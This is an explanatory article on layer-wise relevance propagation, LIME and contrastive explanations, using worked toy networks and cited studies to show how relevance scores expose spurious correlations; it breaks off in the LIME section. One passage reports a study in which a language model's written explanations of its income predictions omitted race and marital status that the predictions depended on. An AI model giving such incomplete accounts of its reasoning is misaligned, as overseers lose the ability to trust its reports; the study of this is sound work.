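# Layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and contrastive explanations: computing feature relevance and using it to find spurious correlations

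## What relevance scores are and when a correlation is spurious

Feature relevance methods explain individual predictions of a trained machine-learning model. They estimate which parts of the input, such as pixels of a photograph or words of an email, the prediction depended on. People use them to decide whether to act on a prediction, and to find out whether a model that does well in tests does so for a bad reason, such as recognising horses by a caption in the corner of the picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME and contrastive explanations are three such methods, and they work in quite different ways.

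### Classifiers, layers and logits

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "horse" or "car". Its developers collect examples with known labels (the training set), and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) until the outputs mostly agree with the labels.

Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their output in layers. The first layer holds the input. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies an activation function to the sum, and passes the result on. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a unit's sum is −2.0, and its activation function, the S-shaped sigmoid, turns that into about 0.12. Another common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative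 ones into 0, so ReLU(4) = 4 and ReLU(−1) = 0. The units between the input and output are called hidden units.

The last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the highest logit.

An invented network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Call it the object-and-tag model. Its task is to tell photographs of horses from photographs of cars. The input o (for object) is 1 if the photograph shows a horse and 0 if it does not. The input t is 1 if the photograph carries a source tag, a line of text naming where the picture came from, and 0 if it carries none. Two hidden units combine these inputs:

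h1 = ReLU(o + 3t)

h2 = ReLU(2o − t)

The logit for "horse" is h1 + h2, and the logit for "car" is always 2.5. Only four inputs are possible:

| Photograph | o | t | h1 | h2 | Horse score | Car score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither horse nor tag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | car |
| Horse only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | horse |
| Tag only | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | horse |
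| Horse and tag | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | horse |

The softmax converts scores of 5 for "horse" and 2.5 for "car" into probabilities of about 92% and 8%, and scores of 3 and 2.5 into 62% and 38%.

The horse alone gives a score of 3 and so does the tag alone, but together they give 5 because the tag has a negative weight in h2. When a horse is present, the tag lowers h2 from 2 to 1. When there is no horse, the tag makes the sum inside h2 −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the negative weight has no effect. Removing the tag from the full photograph therefore lowers the score by 2, but adding it to an empty one raises the score by 3. Even with every number in the network known, there is more than one defensible answer to how much of the 5 belongs to the tag, which is part of why several relevance methods exist and can disagree.

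### Explaining one prediction

A post-hoc explanation is computed from a trained model without changing it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the explanation of a prediction as text or images that help a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation is a short weighted list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge before acting on the prediction.

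Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two decisions that such an explanation can inform: whether to trust a particular prediction enough to act on it, and whether to trust the model enough to use it. The second decision requires explanations of many representative predictions. Explanations also help developers repair a network by showing them what it responds to.

The weights in the flu list are relevance scores, which are numbers that a method gives to the input features to show how much each counted for or against one prediction. A positive score marks evidence for the class and a negative score evidence against it. A score always refers to one output of the network. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that LRP produces a separate set of scores for each possible class, so the same word can count in favour of one topic and against another. For images, software usually draws the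 scores as colours over the pixels, in a picture called a heatmap.

Relevance scores also apply to only one input at a time. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a network that recognises ships. In some photographs the wheelhouse gets most of the relevance, and in others the sails or the bow do. Averaging the heatmaps of all the ships gives only a blob in the centre of the image, which describes the collection accurately but doesn't help explain any single prediction.

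*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP, which starts from the score of a class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share of it. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the relevance scores. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a contrastive method, which looks for a minimal set of present features that is enough to keep the predicted class and a minimal set of absent features whose addition would change it.

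### Spurious features and a clever horse

A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has "no meaningful connection" to the task, a phrase from *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The paper's example is a hospital's tag on a hand X-ray, when the task is to estimate the patient's age. If the tag appears only on young children's X-rays, it predicts age very well in that collection, although it has no clinical bearing on age. Calculations on the data can't settle whether a feature is spurious, and Adebayo and colleagues note that this judgment ultimately takes expertise in the subject.

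Statisticians use "spurious" in another sense, for any correlation that is not causal, whether chance or some third variable produced it. Such a correlation can still be useful, as Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. The brightness of the night rises and falls with the range of the tides because the phase of the moon drives both, so a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well. Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold in new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it could do social harm. These objections often apply together, as they nearly do for the source tag, but not always. A medical model might benefit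 from a real sign of disease that no doctor has ever noticed, and the only objection would be that a human would not use it.

Spurious correlations get into data in different ways. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds live near water, so the background predicts the label in the world as well as in the dataset, even though it is not what makes a bird a waterbird. A signature on the photographs of one class predicts the label only because of how somebody put the dataset together, and the same is true of the source tag. Collecting more photographs from other places would probably remove these two correlations, whereas more photographs of wild birds would still mostly show waterbirds near water.

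A model trained on data with a spurious correlation does not necessarily rely on it. A second invented network, the object-only model, has a horse score of 3o and, as before, a car score of 2.5. It could have learnt from the same tagged photographs as the object-and-tag model, but the tag does not affect its output. A model that does rely on a spurious feature has learnt a shortcut. If the shortcut leads to right answers, this is usually called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse of that name.

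Hans was a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers to sums and other questions with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing him with numbers written on cards. Hans answered correctly in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, but in 8% of the 49 trials in which nobody present knew it. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He was responding to slight head movements that questioners made unintentionally. They bent forward after asking the question, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads slightly upward when he reached the right number, which made him stop.

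The same problem has many other names. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that research communities with a common goal have developed separate vocabularies and mostly cite their own members.

### Why test accuracy does not expose it

Spectators had good reason to be impressed by Hans, whose record was excellent as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. The standard test of a classifier has a similar weakness. Developers hold back some of the labelled examples, usually chosen at random, run the finished model on them, and count the share of right answers, called the test accuracy. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against one that relies on a spurious feature, because a random split leaves the source tags on horse photographs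 in both the training and test sets.

Suppose we test the two invented networks on 500 horse photographs, 100 of them with a source tag, and 500 car photographs without tags. (In the real image collection that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, about one fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.) The object-and-tag model gives the horses a score of 3 or 5 and the cars a score of 0, so it classifies all 1,000 photographs correctly. The object-only model does too. If we then paste a source tag onto every car photograph, the object-only model still makes no mistakes, but the object-and-tag model classifies all 500 cars as horses and its accuracy falls to 50%.

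Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a comparable experiment with a small real network. They trained it to tell pictures of stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the classes. At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: the shape of the object, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on similar pictures cannot distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended one.

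A model can reach high accuracy on realistic data while relying on spurious correlations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Delzer and Bender note that the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. Developers can then end up choosing the version that exploits those correlations best.

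Reliance on a spurious feature is not always harmful. People also use context, and a network that is slightly more confident about a horse because of the stable behind it may never cause trouble. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a benchmark for this kind of reliance, considers it harmful when the spurious feature is enough to trigger the class with no object in the image. The object-and-tag model meets this criterion, since the tag alone scores 3 against 2.5.

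Pasting tags onto cars exposed the problem at once, but only someone who already suspected the tag would think to try this. An explanation could highlight the tag before anyone suspects it.

### A bad model or a bad explanation

Suppose a heatmap for a horse photograph shows most of the relevance on the source tag. The result looks wrong, and it could be wrong in two very different ways.

The problem may be in the model. If the heatmap comes from the object-and-tag model, it is broadly correct, because the tag does raise the horse score from 3 to 5. In that case, the model or its training data needs to be fixed.

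The explanation may also be wrong. If the same heatmap comes from the object-only model, it is a false alarm, because the tag cannot change that model's score. A developer who trusts the heatmap will reject a sound model. The opposite error is an omission, such as a heatmap for the object-and-tag model that highlights only the horse and leaves out the tag, even though the score depends on it. Omissions are probably more dangerous in practice, because the heatmap looks sensible and nobody has a reason to look further.

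False alarms and omissions are both failures of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model's output actually depends on. They are not peculiar to heatmaps. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) studies the explanations that language models write about their own answers and finds both errors there, under the names "spurious attribution" and "critical omission". In one case Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a person's income and did not mention race or marital status in its explanation, although its prediction changed when the researchers varied those attributes. (The word "spurious" in that paper's term describes the explanation. The feature itself might be perfectly relevant to the task.)

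Inspecting a heatmap more closely does not show whether the model or the explanation is at fault. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls it impossible to distinguish an artefact of the method from something the network has learnt badly. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) considered testing explanations by experiment, such as by altering the most relevant pixels and measuring how far the score drops. They found no test that could separate errors in the model from errors in the method and from the side effects of altering the image. An altered photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They therefore turned to mathematical conditions that any good method should meet.

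That pessimism is a little too strong for a single, well-defined feature like the tag. The invented networks are easy to check by setting t to 0 in the photograph with both horse and tag. The horse score falls from 5 to 3 in the object-and-tag model and stays at 3 in the object-only model. In a real photograph, someone has to choose what replaces the tag's pixels, and the network will respond to the replacement as well.

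## Computing relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP passes a class's score back through the network, using a formula called a propagation rule to determine how much of the score each unit receives. Researchers have proposed many rules since 2015, and the choice of rule can change which feature is ranked most relevant.

### From the logit back to the pixels

The procedure starts with a forward pass, in which the network runs on the input and the software stores the value of every unit. The user then chooses which output to explain, normally the logit of the predicted class. A logit is a better starting point than a probability because the softmax makes every probability depend on all the classes, so the probability of "horse" can rise just because the score for "car" has fallen. The chosen logit becomes the relevance of its output unit, and the other output units get a relevance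 of 0.

The backward pass redistributes this relevance layer by layer. Suppose unit i has the value xᵢ and feeds unit j through a connection with weight wᵢⱼ. It contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to j's weighted sum, zⱼ. Under the basic rule, i gets back the same fraction of j's relevance Rⱼ as it contributed to the sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The sum runs over all the units that i feeds, because i receives a portion of each one's relevance. An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

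In the object-and-tag model, a photograph with both a horse and a source tag (o = 1, t = 1) has a horse score of 5. The basic rule divides it as follows:

1. The score is the sum of h1 = 4 and h2 = 1, so h1 gets a relevance of 4 and h2 gets 1.
2. The object contributed 1 to h1 and the tag contributed 3. They get 1 and 3 of its relevance.
3. The object contributed 2 to h2 and the tag contributed −1, which makes a sum of 1. They get 2 and −1.

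The object's relevance is therefore 1 + 2 = 3, and the tag's is 3 − 1 = 2.

A color photograph has three input values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and LRP gives each value a score. The software usually adds the three scores to get one per pixel, so 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.5. Language models represent each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and the scores for those numbers are added in the same way to get one score for the piece.

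### Conservation and what absorbs relevance

The scores 3 and 2 add up to 5, the logit being explained. This property is called conservation. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) states that no relevance appears or disappears between layers, so the total in every layer equals the output.

Because LRP conserves relevance, each score is a share of the output, so a tag with a relevance of 2 accounts for two fifths of a horse score of 5. Conservation also distinguishes LRP from sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the output would react to a small change in each input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares the two methods on a photograph of a scooter. LRP highlights only parts of the scooter, while sensitivity analysis highlights parts of the empty street, because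 drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the score.

On its own, though, conservation is a weak requirement. Giving all 5 points to the tag would satisfy it, and so would giving them all to the object. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* that many decompositions add up correctly. The rest of the justification for any particular decomposition has to come from the propagation rule.

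In most real networks the input scores don't add up exactly to the logit either, because units usually add a constant, called a bias, to their weighted sum. The original paper treats the bias as an extra input that always has the value 1, as Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues explain in *AttnLRP* (2024). The bias takes a share of the relevance and passes none of it on. For example, a unit with contributions of 1 and 3 and a bias of −2 has a sum of 2. If its relevance is also 2, the inputs get 1 and 3 and the bias gets −2. The inputs alone get twice the unit's relevance, so the total is right only if we count the bias. The car score in the object-and-tag model is an extreme case because it is a constant 2.5. An explanation of "car" therefore gives all the relevance to the bias and 0 to both inputs.

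Achtibat and colleagues mention that strict conservation can be enforced by either spreading the bias's share equally over the inputs or leaving the bias out of the calculation. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues spread it equally in the final step of an older type of image classifier. The scores then add up to the classifier's output, but each one includes a small amount unrelated to its feature.

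### The basic rule and the gradient

In a ReLU network, applying the basic rule in every layer gives the same scores as multiplying each input by its gradient (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*). The gradient is the rate at which the logit changes with that input.

Suppose that every unit j in some layer has the relevance aⱼcⱼ, where aⱼ is the unit's output and cⱼ is the gradient of the logit with respect to that output. This is true at the top of the network, where the relevance is the logit itself and the gradient is 1. The basic rule then gives unit i, one layer further down, the following relevance:

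Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼcⱼ

If the ReLU of unit j is active, then aⱼ = zⱼ, so the two cancel and leave xᵢwᵢⱼcⱼ. If it is inactive, aⱼ is 0 and so is the term. So Rᵢ is xᵢ multiplied by the sum of wᵢⱼcⱼ over the active units, and by the chain rule that sum is the gradient with respect to xᵢ. The same argument applies to each lower layer, down to the input.

This holds in the example. With both inputs at 1, both hidden units are active, so the horse score is (o + 3t) + (2o − t) = 3o + 2t. The gradients are 3 and 2, and multiplying them by inputs of 1 gives 3 and 2.

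This makes the basic rule easy to compute, but the gradient's faults carry over to the scores. In deep networks the gradient can vary erratically between neighbouring inputs (gradient shattering), which makes the heatmap speckled. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that the basic rule works well in small networks but produces overly complex heatmaps in deeper ones. The rule also always gives an input of 0 a relevance of 0, even if the prediction depended on that input being absent.

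### Other propagation rules

The basic rule also has trouble when a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 10 from one input and −9 from another, its sum is 1, and the rule gives those inputs 10 times and −9 times the unit's relevance. The epsilon rule reduces this effect by adding a small constant to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

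With ε = 1, the factors 10 and −9 become 5 and −4.5. They now add up to 0.5, so the constant has absorbed half of the unit's relevance. A very small ε only prevents division by zero and has a negligible effect on conservation. A larger ε also suppresses weak and noisy contributions, but more relevance is lost between the output and the input.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. Writing zᵢⱼ⁺ and zᵢⱼ⁻ for the positive and negative contributions, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ for their sums, the rule is:

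Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

(Kohlbrenner and colleagues give β the opposite sign, so their condition is α + β = 1.) Samek and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1, which produces sharp heatmaps for many networks and still shows evidence against the class. The unit with contributions of 10 and −9 now passes on its relevance with factors of 2 and −1, no matter how nearly the contributions cancel. The formula needs an exception for units without negative contributions, such as h1 in the example, because it would otherwise pass on twice their relevance.

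Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions. In the object-and-tag model, h1 still gives 1 to the object and 3 to the tag, but h2 gives its whole relevance of 1 to the object. The totals are 2 for the object and 3 for the tag, so the tag now ranks first, even though the model, the photograph and the prediction are unchanged.

The positive-only rule has a mathematical justification called deep Taylor decomposition, which Samek and colleagues summarise. It compares each unit's input with a reference input at which the unit's output just reaches zero. It finds this reference by lowering only the inputs that contribute positively. For h2 = ReLU(2o − t), this means lowering o from 1 to 0.5 while t stays at 1. The object's share is its weight times the change, 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the tag's share is 0 because the tag did not change. The basic rule follows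 from the same kind of calculation with an all-zero reference. The two rules disagree about the tag because they compare the photograph with different reference inputs.

The gamma rule lies between these two. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes it as a way to reduce noise. It multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before applying the basic rule. When γ is 0, the result is the same as the basic rule's, and as γ grows, it approaches that of the positive-only rule. In the example, the object and the tag receive equal relevance at γ = 0.5.

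The input layer often needs a rule of its own. The derivation of the positive-only rule assumes that a unit's inputs are never negative, which is true after a ReLU but often false for pixels, because developers commonly shift pixel values so that their average is 0. The rule designed for this case, known as the z^B rule, uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, lᵢ and uᵢ. It replaces each contribution zᵢⱼ in the basic rule with:

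xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻

Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the sum of these adjusted contributions. When both inputs are 1, the z^B rule gives the same result as the positive-only rule. The photograph with a horse but no tag has a score of 3. The basic rule gives all 3 points to the object, but the z^B rule gives about 2.33 to the object and 0.67 to the missing tag, because a tag would have lowered h2.

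The flat rule is a simpler option for layers close to the input. It ignores weights and values and divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. In an image network, each early unit receives input from only a small patch of the picture, so the rule just spreads the relevance over that patch. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn against using it in fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole layer below. In the example, it gives each feature 2.5 whatever the weights.

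Max-pooling layers, which are common in image networks, have no weights. They shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each small group of units. The usual treatment gives all the relevance to the unit that had the largest value, since the output was a copy of that value. The alternative shares the relevance in proportion to the values, as if the layer had added them up. This makes smoother heatmaps but gives relevance to units whose values the layer discarded.

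The results for the photograph with both horse and tag are:

| Rule | Object | Tag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1, hidden units only) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Gamma (γ = 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Positive-only | 2 | 3 | 5 |

An ε of 1 is far too large for a network with such small values. It halves the relevance that h2 passes on but reduces what h1 passes on by only a fifth, which gives the tag slightly more relevance than the other feature. We can't settle the order by removing features from the photograph either, because the two features are interchangeable in their effect on the model's outputs across the four possible photographs. Any difference in their relevance comes from the way the hidden units combine them.

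### Mixing rules by layer

Early users of LRP applied a single rule throughout the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show a problem with this, using a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. With the positive-only rule in every layer, the heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" highlight almost the same areas. The rule highlights whatever strongly activated the network, regardless of the class, and researchers later found that randomising the network's last layers barely changes the rule's heatmaps. The alpha-beta rule can also reverse the sign of every score if the logit is negative, and the basic rule produced speckled heatmaps.

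Practitioners therefore began to use different rules in different parts of an image network. They apply the epsilon or basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, which separate the classes. To avoid gradient shattering, they use the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below, which detect local patterns. They use the flat or z^B rule in the input layer. Using the flat rule in more of the early layers makes the heatmap coarser, so it shows where the cat is instead of the pattern of its fur.

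People adopted this practice because the heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested it on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007 and 50,000 from ImageNet, in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Their score was the share of positive relevance inside the box divided by the box's share of the image area. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains half of the positive relevance, the score is 2. Spreading relevance evenly over the image gives a score of 1.

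| Rules | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, α = 2, flat at the input | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Mixed, α = 2 | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Mixed, α = 1, flat at the input | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| Basic rule everywhere | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Alpha-beta everywhere, α = 2 | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| Positive-only everywhere | 1.49 | 1.61 |

The advantage of mixing is clear on Pascal VOC, where many images contain several kinds of object, but less clear on ImageNet, where each image has one labelled object. On ImageNet, the mixtures with α = 1 barely beat the uniform alpha-beta rule. Without the correction for box size, the best mixture put 71.4% of the positive relevance inside the box, compared with 70.6% for the uniform alpha-beta rule and about 69% for the other three mixtures. The basic rule did much worse on ImageNet than on Pascal VOC, probably because the ImageNet network was deeper.

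These figures measure localisation, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the networks rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with average colours, and found that covering the object lowered the score more. That supports the assumption on average, but not for every image. If a network recognised horses by a source tag, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag and do badly on the localisation test. The test is therefore a poor guide to which rules best expose spurious features.

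Binder and colleagues had earlier compared rules without relying on the object's location. They replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the falling class score. A smaller area means the heatmap was better at finding the pixels that mattered. On 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the epsilon rule scored 37.1 and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 scored 56.1. On ImageNet and on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, the epsilon rule did better than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 at all three values of ε they tried, and the positive-only rule came last. They did not test mixtures, so their experiment can't show whether mixing improves faithfulness, but it does count against choosing the alpha-beta rule for its tidy-looking heatmaps.

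### Attention and normalisation in transformers

Most language models and many image models are now transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. Each token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens in the attention layers. The network also computes these attention weights from the input, using a softmax. The rules described so far assume fixed weights, so they don't determine how to divide relevance between the attention weights and the vectors they multiply.

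Multiplying gradient by input does not solve the problem, because it counts the relevance of a product twice. When an attention weight a is multiplied by a value v, the gradient with respect to a is v and the gradient with respect to v is a, so each factor gets the full product av. If the product is 6, each factor gets a relevance of 6, for a total of 12.

Normalisation layers cause a different difficulty because they divide each vector by a measure of its own size, so every output depends on every input through the divisor. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable explanations of transformers. According to Achtibat and colleagues, it addressed this by stopping relevance from flowing through the softmax and the divisor, in effect treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants. This improves conservation, but no relevance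 reaches the computations that produced the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that early versions of LRP for transformers also skipped the feed-forward layers between the attention layers.

Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to carry relevance through all of these parts. They approximate each operation by a linear function near a chosen point and derive the shares from its slopes. For the product of attention weights A and values V, with output O, the relevance of the weight that token j gives to token i is:

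R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

The index p runs over the components of the vector. The 2 in the denominator gives each factor half the relevance of every product, so a product of 6 contributes 3 to each factor and the total is correct again.

The softmax needs a rule of its own. If xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ the corresponding output and R′ᵢ the relevance of that output, the rule is:

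Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

For example, the softmax turns inputs of 2 and 0 into about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, the first input gets 2 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second gets 0. A hidden bias absorbs the remaining 0.76. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance by arguing that a softmax produces equal positive outputs even when all its inputs are 0, so part of its output can't be due to the inputs. They report that earlier rules, which forced strict conservation here, could become numerically unstable.

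A basic normalisation layer outputs 0 when its input is 0, so the same argument for a bias term does not apply. AttnLRP passes each component's relevance through normalisation unchanged. For the remaining linear layers, Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule in language models and the gamma rule in image transformers, where heatmaps are noisier.

The calculation takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass, so it is practical to compute and compare heatmaps for thousands of inputs. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a simple implementation that multiplies each input by a gradient, but changes how the software computes the gradient at activation functions, attention and normalisation.

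Transformers also receive information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing methods, including AttnLRP, ignore the relevance of this information and therefore violate conservation. Without positional relevance, it could be hard to diagnose a model that relies on a word's position rather than the word itself.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use these scores to change what a model does. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, applied AttnLRP to models that answer questions about images and sound. Text tokens received most of the relevance, and the imbalance tended to be greatest when the answer was wrong. Adjusting the models' internal values so that relevance shifted towards the image reduced the number of objects they invented. (Their technique is called LIME, but it has no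 connection with the explanation method of the same name.)

### Supporting new architectures and choosing rules by measurement

AttnLRP's software needs an adapted copy of each type of model. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias introduced in December 2025, is meant to avoid this by defining rules for elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software records these operations in a graph so that it can compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backwards.

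The graph does not store everything that LRP needs. The gradient of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so the software does not need to store the values of a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. When these values are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the calculation, continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can reconstruct them, and then completes the step. Lee and Millan Arias call the postponed calculation a promise.

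Lee and Millan Arias implemented rules for 47 operations and checked them against 15 models for text, images and sound, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' graphs. They tested explanation quality on only four models. For an image transformer, they covered the most relevant patches first and then, in a separate run, the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two score curves. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, which isn't surprising because Lee and Millan Arias had set their rules to imitate AttnLRP. Multiplying input by gradient scored about 0. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP, at 9.7 images a second against 6.0, but needed 1.6 GB of memory against 0.96. On an older convolutional network, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for the established LRP library Zennit.

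Defining a relevance rule for an operation is also easier than finding the right one. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the terms. If the terms are 2 and −1 and their sum has a relevance of 1, they get about 0.67 and 0.33, whereas the basic rule would give them 2 and −1. The proposed rule therefore gives −1 positive relevance, as if it had raised the sum.

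Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) chose their rules by experiment in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They studied large models trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells to find out whether the models identified cell types by genes that biologists consider characteristic of them. Before interpreting any scores, they compared several explanation methods on each model. They altered genes in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and calculated the difference between the areas under the two score curves. A larger difference means a more faithful explanation, but the sizes are not comparable between models.

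| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights as constants | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Pythia and Gemma2 are language models that other researchers had adapted to take lists of gene names as input, and scGPT is a transformer built for gene data. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used different LRP rules for different models, because the AttnLRP rules did better on Pythia and scGPT while treating the attention weights as constants did better on Gemma2. The two versions of LRP differed only slightly compared with how much both outperformed gradient times input, which did worse than a random order on both language models. For another model, which predicts how a cell responds when one gene is altered, switching between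 the versions hardly changed the ranking of the inputs (correlations of 0.999 and 0.946).

With the chosen rules, the characteristic genes ranked well above chance in every cell-typing model. When the models had to distinguish closely related blood cell types, these genes ranked higher in correct predictions than in wrong ones. Relevance was also concentrated near the beginning of the gene lists given to Pythia and Gemma2. The models might be using a shortcut, relying on a gene's position more than its identity. But the lists are sorted to put the cell's most active genes first, and those genes may well be informative. The relevance scores alone could not distinguish these explanations.

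## Explaining a prediction with LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only a model's outputs, whereas LRP needs access to every weight and unit of a network. LIME therefore also works on random forests, models behind a web service, and any other classifier that a user can run many times. It fits a simple model, called a surrogate model because it imitates the complex one near a single input.

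### The algorithm

LIME describes the input in terms that people understand, even if the model itself uses others. For text, this description is a list of ones and zeros recording which words are present. For an image, it records which superpixels are visible, a superpixel being a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels. The original input is a list of ones. The procedure then has six steps:

1. Split the input into words or superpixels.
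2. Make many altered copies, each with a random subset of these features switched off. In text the words disappear, and in an image a plain colour covers the superpixels.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output for the class in question, usually a probability.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Select the K features that best account for the outputs.
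6. Fit a weighted linear model to the outputs, using only those K features, and read its coefficients as relevance scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

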